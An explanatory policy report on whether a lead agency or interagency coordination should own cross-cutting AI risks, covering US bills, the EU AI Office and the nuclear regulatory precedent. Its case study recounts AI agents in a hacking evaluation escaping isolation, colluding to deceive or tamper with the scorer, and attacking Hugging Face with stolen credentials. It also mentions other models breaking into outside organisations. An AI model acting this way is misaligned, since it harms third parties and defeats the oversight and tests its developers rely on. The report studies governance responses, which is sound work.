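# Who in government should own cross-cutting AI risks: a lead agency or coordination between agencies

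## What it means for an AI risk to have an owner

Governments divide their work by subject. One department handles trade and another policing, and specialised regulators oversee banks, medicines or aircraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this arrangement badly because the same system can write software, give medical advice and look for weaknesses in a computer network, so each of many agencies is responsible for only part of the harm it might do. A risk is orphaned when no part of government has the job of preventing the whole risk and answering for it.

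A government can assign responsibility for a cross-cutting AI risk in two broad ways. It can name a lead agency, which takes primary responsibility whether or not other bodies keep parts of the work. Or it can leave powers where they are and set up a coordinating body, such as a council or task force, through which agencies share information and align what they do. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People worry about already familiar harms from these models, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice, and about harms that would be catastrophic, such as loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

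The word "owner" comes from corporate risk management, where a named person is responsible for each listed risk. Here it means a public body that must assess a risk, act on it or get others to act, and answer for failure. The company that builds an AI system has its own duties but is not an owner in this sense.

### What an owner does

The job breaks down into five functions:

1. Assessing the risk, which means finding out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For AI this usually takes access to the models and staff who can test them.
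2. Making rules that bind people outside government. An agency normally needs a grant of power from the legislature to do this.
3. Enforcing the rules by inspecting, demanding documents, fining, suing or ordering a company to stop.
4. Responding to an incident while it is going on, and working out afterwards what happened.
5. Answering to the legislature, so that a particular official has to explain a failure to the people who set the budget and can change the law.

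One body can hold nearly all of these functions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies reactor risks, writes safety rules, inspects plants, fines operators, runs an incident centre and sends its commissioners to testify before Congress. The United States splits the functions for aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes. Few people would say that aviation safety lacks an owner, so splitting the functions does not in itself leave a risk without one.

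Splitting the functions among agencies puts the fifth most at risk. Each agency head can give Congress a truthful account of one part of the work, but there may be nobody who has to explain why the work as a whole failed. Under this definition, a body with few powers of its own can still be an owner if it can get others to act and takes the blame when they don't.

### Underlap and overlap

A risk can lack an owner because nobody has authority over it, or because many agencies share it and none leads. The title of the legal scholar Jacob Gersen's 2006 article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, has a term for each condition. Weaver (2014) cites the article on how decision-making authority is divided among government institutions. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) sorts grants of power by whether they go to one agency or several, and by whether they cover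 all or part of a policy field. Overlap exists where two agencies receive concurrent authority, and underlap where neither receives any.

Overlap occurs where two or more agencies have authority over the same part of a field, and underlap occurs where no agency has authority. A single field can easily have both.

Gersen points out that it is also often unclear whether one, two or no agencies have authority, and that doubt about whether two agencies hold a power is closely related to doubt about whether either does. Agencies are the first to interpret their own authority, and they sometimes interpret it narrowly. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, a position the Supreme Court rejected in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco, then asserted that it could. Gersen suggests that agencies that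 hold back like this may value their autonomy more than a larger remit. If he is right, a risk can go without an owner for years even though a court would have found that some agency had authority over it.

Legislators may leave the limits of agencies' jurisdiction vague on purpose. According to Gersen, Congress can use this uncertainty as an incentive, since agencies that hope to expand may build expertise and claim the authority. He also relays a warning that this could set off an undesirable race to be first.

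Scholars have paid far more attention to overlaps between agencies' powers than to gaps between them. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) describes US lawmakers as frequently giving agencies overlapping and fragmented powers. The article *Duplicative Delegations* traces most such duplication to accident, or to Congress's pursuit of some other aim. Duplication can be useful, because a second agency may catch what the first one misses, as an airbag backs up a seat belt. But agencies, unlike airbags, react to each other. Gersen reports a formal model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which the value of a second agency depends on how close the agencies' preferences are to the legislature's. When they are far apart, duplication pulls policy closer to what the legislature wanted. When they are already close, each agency tends to leave the effort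 to the other, and the result is worse than with one agency alone. Overlap can then leave a risk without an owner, because each agency assumes the other is handling it.

Camacho and Glicksman (2020) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that overlap also differs from coordination. A government can change how much agencies' powers overlap without changing how much the agencies act together, and vice versa. Their example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They think Congress strengthened coordination among bank regulators but never considered adding overlap, which might have worked better by stopping banks from choosing the weakest regulator as their only one.

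Agencies that lack a power cannot gain it through coordination; they need a new law or a new interpretation of an existing one. When several agencies already have the power, someone must decide which of them acts first and which is accountable if none does.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Both conditions occurred together in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

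The isolation failed, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the sequence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They came across traces of other agents through a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had a way to compute the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained that way, so they turned to large joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.

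On 11 July, one of those projects grew into an attack by roughly 700 agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and acknowledged that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

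Which US body held each of the five functions?

The independent assessment came from outside government. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another private group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them, set the range of dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions and says it left no important redaction unexplained. But it acknowledges worrying that a report like this could deter other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some judgment calls in drafting. The assessment's scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for putting things right, whereas a public body with a right of entry could have set its own scope.

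The nearest federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American safety institute. Safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Baird (2026) notes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that NIST is not a regulator and works by building consensus standards.

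No federal statute specifies how developers must contain a model under test. In October 2026, Baird, a former senior adviser to the US commerce secretary, described Congress and the president as far from consensus on what government's role should be. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is mostly about disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, but it does not prescribe how to seal a test environment.

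Another difficulty is that much existing law applies to products and the people who buy them. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the incident as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The difference matters because a consumer protection claim is easier to bring over something that reached consumers.

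By contrast, many authorities could have handled enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices nationwide. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime, although the main federal hacking statute covers intentional break-ins, and it is not obvious who intended this one. States have their own consumer protection and privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, a coalition of 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, saying it may have broken those laws and demanding answers.

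California went furthest. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He had no rule on containment to enforce, so he relied on general law. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. According to Boone, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

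Part of the dispute is about how much information OpenAI gave Bonta's office. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), Bonta told reporters that OpenAI had disclosed 80 incidents of loss of control and access to outside networks and websites, but had withheld the detail his office needed to evaluate them. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the company responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with his office. METR, which had no legal powers, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. If Bonta's account is accurate, METR had better access than the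 official who could issue subpoenas.

The United States has capable agencies for responding to a cyberattack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps organisations defend themselves and recover, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation looks for the culprit. Both developed to deal with hostile outsiders, but this attack came from an American company's own test, and the quickest remedy was for that company to switch its agents off. No federal agency had the specific job of noticing that a test had escaped and ordering a halt. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs stopped, and METR could not establish why so many stopped at once.

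The remaining part of ownership is answering to the legislature. Johnson reports that METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, but METR cannot answer for a government failure. The director of the standards institute could account for standards, the head of the cyber agency for defence, and the head of the FBI for investigation. Bonta answers to the voters of one state. Congress would have had no obvious official to summon to explain why nobody in government had prevented the break-in.

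### Where the functions usually sit

Proposals for filling that gap mostly involve five kinds of institution: a dedicated AI regulator, a coordinating body of existing agencies, a safety institute, a national security agency, and a risk management function at the centre of government. The last could, for instance, be a national register of serious risks or a chief risk officer who checks that each risk has an owner.

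*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a 2023 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, compared a new agency, an office in an existing agency and an office in the White House. A new agency could cover AI issues that existing departments would otherwise miss, but would be slow and costly to set up. An office in an existing agency could use that agency's powers, but might inherit its narrow view. A White House office could mediate between agencies as a neutral party, but could not regulate directly and would have little control over independent agencies.

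The table gives the usual pattern for each of the five kinds. Particular institutions depart from it, sometimes a long way.

| Option | Assessing | Making rules | Enforcing | Responding to incidents | Answering to the legislature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated regulator | Yes | Yes, within its statute | Yes | Partly: can order companies to act | Yes, for the risks its statute covers |
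| Coordinating body | Pools its members' work | No, members keep this power | No, members keep this power | Shares information | Mostly through each member, for its own part |
| Safety institute | Yes, its main work | No, but offers guidance | No | Technical advice | For its testing, usually through a parent department |
| Security agency | Yes, often in secret | Seldom for private companies | Seldom against developers | Yes, especially for attacks | Yes, often behind closed doors |
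| Central risk management | Compiles and compares assessments | No | No | Brings departments together | Through ministers or the head of government |

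## The case for a dedicated AI regulator

Supporters of a dedicated regulator see its main advantage as combining assessment, rule-making and enforcement in one agency. People who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. If a dozen agencies hire two or three each, none will have a team that can question a developer's account of its own model, but a single agency might.

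Supporters also want one official to be accountable for AI risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had no obvious official to summon, whereas the head of an AI agency could not have shifted responsibility to another department. They want to close gaps between jurisdictions too. Consumer protection law is hard to apply to a prototype that its maker never sold, but a law governing the development of powerful models would cover it.

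The remaining argument is that a regulator created by statute would be more permanent than executive arrangements. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order at the start of June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A president can revoke arrangements like these alone, but abolishing an agency that Congress created takes another statute.

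### From Tutt's proposal to Khanna's

*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a dedicated regulator five years before ChatGPT was released. Tutt modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The agency would sort algorithms by how dangerous they were, set standards for testing and disclosure, and require approval before sale for only the riskiest. Tutt doubted that lawsuits could control these dangers, since a court acts after the harm and may be unable to work out why a complex algorithm caused it.

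Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a five-member commission for large online platforms in his 2022 Digital Platform Commission Act, and revised the bill in 2023 to cover AI more explicitly. The best-known call for a new AI agency came that May from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that the agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

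In December 2024, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a more modest plan to create an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, returned to the larger idea in June 2026, calling for an agency modeled on the federal commissions that oversee nuclear power and energy. The bills now before Congress mostly follow the senators' approach.

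### Who would run the regulator under each bill

None of the six proposals below had become law by early December 2026. In the table, "the Center" means the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is already part of the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main powers | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing programme; no deployment without taking part | Senate bill |
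| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026) | The Center, under a director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | Draft; its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | A new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary appoints | Rules for safety plans, licences for private verifiers, emergency orders | House bill |
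| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan, November 2026) | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Commerce Department, including the Center | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, a power to block release | Discussion draft |
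| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release; private verifiers | Senate bill |

Unlike the other proposals, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put its AI testing programme in the Energy Department, which has large computers and staff used to handling secrets because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. A developer that deployed an advanced system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The testing programme is meant as a first step, and the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

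The June draft would have relied on the Center, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* places in the Commerce Department. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could set minimum quality standards by rule. Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which does not include the Center.

H.R. 9925 shows that even a bill that names a regulator can spread the work widely. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill, the regulator, an under secretary, would write the rules, receive incident reports and license "independent verification organizations". Each of the largest developers would have to retain one of these private bodies to assess it. The commerce secretary would issue emergency orders. The attorney general, along with state attorneys general who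 opted in, would sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Of these five functions, the under secretary would hold only rule-making outright.

Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in, because reportable incidents include loss of control. Stopping it would have been harder, because an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet that test. It also wound down within about a day, and a verifier that spots an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

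The emergency power is strong where it applies. The secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release, at first for 45 days, and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Responsibility would therefore be clear, but no other agency could act on those grounds if the secretary hesitated. Gersen's work on overlapping powers gives reason to value that kind of backup.

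The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating an owner in the full sense. Its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency authority in their outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues read the draft, government staff would test models before a company used them internally, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The Center could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once.

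The sponsors have changed their position on state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". H.R. 9925 would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) would leave stronger state laws in force. A federal regulator under any of these three bills would therefore be a lead agency, and California and other states could do more.

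None of this is close to becoming law. The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on containing models during testing. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Of the three newest bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor.

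### An independent commission or an office in a department

Bennet's and Khanna's proposals differ from the 2026 bills in who could overrule the regulator. An office inside a department answers to a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president. An independent commission has several members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The law allows no more than three of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to come from one party. Commissioners serve fixed terms that end in different years, so a new president inherits most of a commission but can replace the head of a departmental office at once.

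The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) proposes an extreme version of the departmental office. It creates the post of under secretary in one line of its definitions and lets the commerce secretary make the appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that every other under secretary of commerce needs a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The bill also authorises no money for the office and no special hiring power. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the Center for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. A secretary who disliked the law could appoint a weak under secretary and leave the office short of staff, and Congress would have little control over either choice.

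Housing the regulator in a department still has advantages over creating a commission. One official can decide in hours, whereas a commission needs a majority and sometimes cannot get one. In 2025, as in 2019, the Federal Election Commission lost the quorum it needs for most decisions. A department can also lend a new office other powers, such as the Commerce Department's existing control over exports of advanced AI chips.

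The argument for having one body to blame is weaker if that body is a commission, because each member can blame the others for its decisions. The United States had this debate after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The presidential inquiry, led by John Kemeny, recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commission but in 1980 gave its chairman sole charge during emergencies. An AI commission could give its chair the same emergency authority from the start.

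The nuclear precedent also counts against putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split it up because critics thought promotion was taking priority over safety, and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business grow and sell abroad, so an AI safety office there would again combine promotion and regulation in one agency.

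It is uncertain how much independence a commission can still offer. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, before his term ended and without stating a cause. Earlier that year he had ordered independent commissions to submit their significant rules for White House review. Fixed terms and party balance still make a commission harder for a president to redirect than an under secretary, though by less than the statutes suggest. A free-standing agency with a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency, would be a middle course, close to what Kemeny's inquiry recommended. It would keep AI safety separate from trade promotion and still make one person answerable for failure, but none of the six bills proposes it.

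### Time, money and the breadth of AI

The most practical objection is that a new agency takes time and money to set up while AI models keep improving. H.R. 9925 would give the under secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, and some of that time would be spent finding an under secretary. There is also no existing industry of independent verifiers to license. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government must therefore do the checking itself at first, because a private market will take time to grow.

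Supporters can answer that any serious plan has to pay for the same testers, whichever agency employs them, and that it need not hire many. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. Congress could also build on the existing Center. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). These arguments support an expanded Center better than they support H.R. 9925, which starts a new office and gives it less than the June draft would have given the Center.

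A deeper objection is that AI is a tool, not a sector. At the 2023 hearing where Altman asked for a licensing agency, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI through the authorities that already oversee them. An agency responsible for every use of AI would soon oversee most of the economy. It would have to learn what medical regulators already know about the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and would need similar knowledge of lending, policing and aviation.

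This is a good argument against a regulator as broad as Tutt's, but the 2026 bills mostly avoid it by regulating a few developers and not how AI is used. H.R. 9925 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The European Union similarly has its AI Office oversee general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most uses.

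The narrower remit creates new gaps, because any threshold excludes some risks. H.R. 9925 does not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power, and the under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. A regulator with this remit would move the gaps between jurisdictions, ideally to where the danger is smaller, rather than eliminate them as some supporters promise.

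In September 2026, a broad coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders asking for enforceable safety standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. The groups took no position on which agency should do this work.

### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stall its industry?

Both supporters and opponents of a dedicated AI regulator cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Supporters admire its inspectors, who work full time at nuclear plants. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) uses federal oversight of nuclear plants and large banks as the template for teams of federal examiners inside AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. It does not adopt the NRC's single-agency structure, however, since several existing agencies would develop its hazard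 scale together.

Opponents argue that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stifled the nuclear power industry. Trump's May 2025 order on reforming the agency makes this charge, citing 133 civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 and that were later finished. Of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978, two have entered commercial operation.

The timing supports the charge against the NRC less well than the totals do. The NRC opened in January 1975, when the market for reactors was already weakening. After the 1973 oil shock, growth in electricity demand slowed sharply and borrowing became more expensive. Utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and most of those cancellations would probably have happened under any regulator.

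The rising cost of building reactors is harder to explain without blaming regulation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American costs were climbing before the Three Mile Island accident and were much higher for reactors still under construction when it happened. New safety requirements forced builders to redo work, so regulation surely played a part. But a 2020 study of cost overruns by Eash-Gates and colleagues in *Joule* traced much of the long-run increase to falling productivity on building sites and to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of those indirect costs come from complying with regulation, and nobody has cleanly separated them from the rest.

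The newest American reactors are a better test, because their long delays came after licensing. In 2008 Georgia Power's parent company applied to build two units at the Vogtle plant, and it received the licence in early 2012. The units were due in 2016 and 2017 but entered service in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Work had begun before the detailed design was complete, factory-made sections arrived late or faulty, and Westinghouse, the designer, went bankrupt in 2017. That year utilities in South Carolina abandoned two similar, fully licensed reactors after spending about $9 billion. Finland and France, which have their own regulators, also finished reactors more than a decade late.

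The evidence does not support the claim that the NRC by itself stopped nuclear construction, but its process was slow and expensive for anyone with an unfamiliar design. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said that preparing its application cost more than $500 million. The NRC also had an incentive to err toward caution, because the public would blame it for an accident but not for a plant that nobody built. Congress acknowledged this problem in 2024, when it told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. H.R. 9925 is meant to avoid the same bias by having verifiers judge whether an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although there is no agreed way to measure either.

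Delay would matter more for AI than it did for reactors, because a plant that waits four years for a licence can run for sixty, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. The warning therefore applies most directly to MONITOR, which would require approval before every release, and much less to H.R. 9925, which lets developers release models and restricts them only in an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework with a deadline, which would guard against a queue. The Center must evaluate each model before release, but if it runs out of time the developer may go ahead. Under such a rule, an understaffed regulator would let models through untested rather than hold up the industry.

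## The European Union's AI Office and national authorities

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a law of the kind Congress is debating, splits responsibility for AI between the European Commission and the 27 member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies can build into many products. National authorities supervise most of those products, which the Act calls AI systems. For example, ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT models behind it are general-purpose models.

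The AI Office is closer to the departmental offices in the 2026 US bills than to an independent commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answers to the European Parliament for it.

The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in H.R. 9925. These developers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among those risks, alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Unlike the United States, the EU therefore has a public body with a legal mandate to supervise how developers handle loss of control.

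### What the digital omnibus moved

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the digital omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its model. The final text of the omnibus, from the Council of the EU (2026), makes that power exclusive and extends it to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also makes the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, whose other risks the Commission already oversees under the Digital Services Act.

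Some powers went back to national authorities. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the AI Office will no longer be responsible for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, or for AI in the courts. National authorities also remain responsible for systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and for systems for critical infrastructure.

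The AI Office supervises the underlying model in every case below. The table shows who supervises the company that provides the product.

| Product | Supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| AI feature inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Hiring tool that one company builds on another's model | National authority |
| Medical device, even if the model's developer makes it | National authority |
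| Lending tool that a bank provides itself | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| System that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The omnibus also postponed much of the national authorities' work. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing were due to apply in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. Until these rules apply, national authorities mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its labelling rules.

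### From a harmful product back to its model

Suppose a Spanish company builds a hiring tool on an American developer's model, which carries systemic risk, and the tool unlawfully rejects older applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The company that made the tool reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning about it.
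2. That authority investigates the tool. It can order the company to fix it or take it off the market, and can fine it.
3. If the fault seems to lie in the model and the authority cannot get the information it needs, it asks the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.
4. The AI Office can demand documents from the model's developer and test the model itself. It can then require changes or restrict the model's sale in the EU.

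The developer must also report serious incidents involving its model to the AI Office, so the office might hear of the problem before the national authority does. The national authority remains responsible for the tool, and the AI Office for the model.

If the American developer had also made the hiring tool, the AI Office would handle both the tool and the model. A national authority that suspected a breach could only send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. That is a long wait for an applicant who has missed out on a job, and the developer could have replaced the model by then.

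### Strong powers and a small staff

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

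These powers have limits that matter for loss of control. The omnibus lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its rooms, but only in the EU and only when supervising AI systems. For models, they depend on documents and on access that the developer provides. The Commission's strongest measure is to take a model off the market, which would do little about a model still in testing. The AI Office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

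Staffing is the more immediate constraint. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Virkkunen gave Parliament a slightly higher figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of over 140 in the whole AI Office, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It is unclear how far these counts overlap.

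*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. The omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process. A panel of 60 outside scientists helps make up for the staff shortage and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

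A few dozen people may be enough to question a handful of frontier developers, which was the original argument for concentrating expertise. They are too few to also handle a steady flow of complaints about chatbots and platform features, and the omnibus has just given the AI Office exclusive responsibility for those. Urgent consumer complaints could easily crowd out work on models.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

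The summer's escapes were the AI Office's first big test. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said its own models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao [高], 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

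Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

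*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Even after it opens a case, a fine could be years away. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which certain investigative steps would each restart the five-year limit on fining, up to a total of ten years.

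The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Some lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

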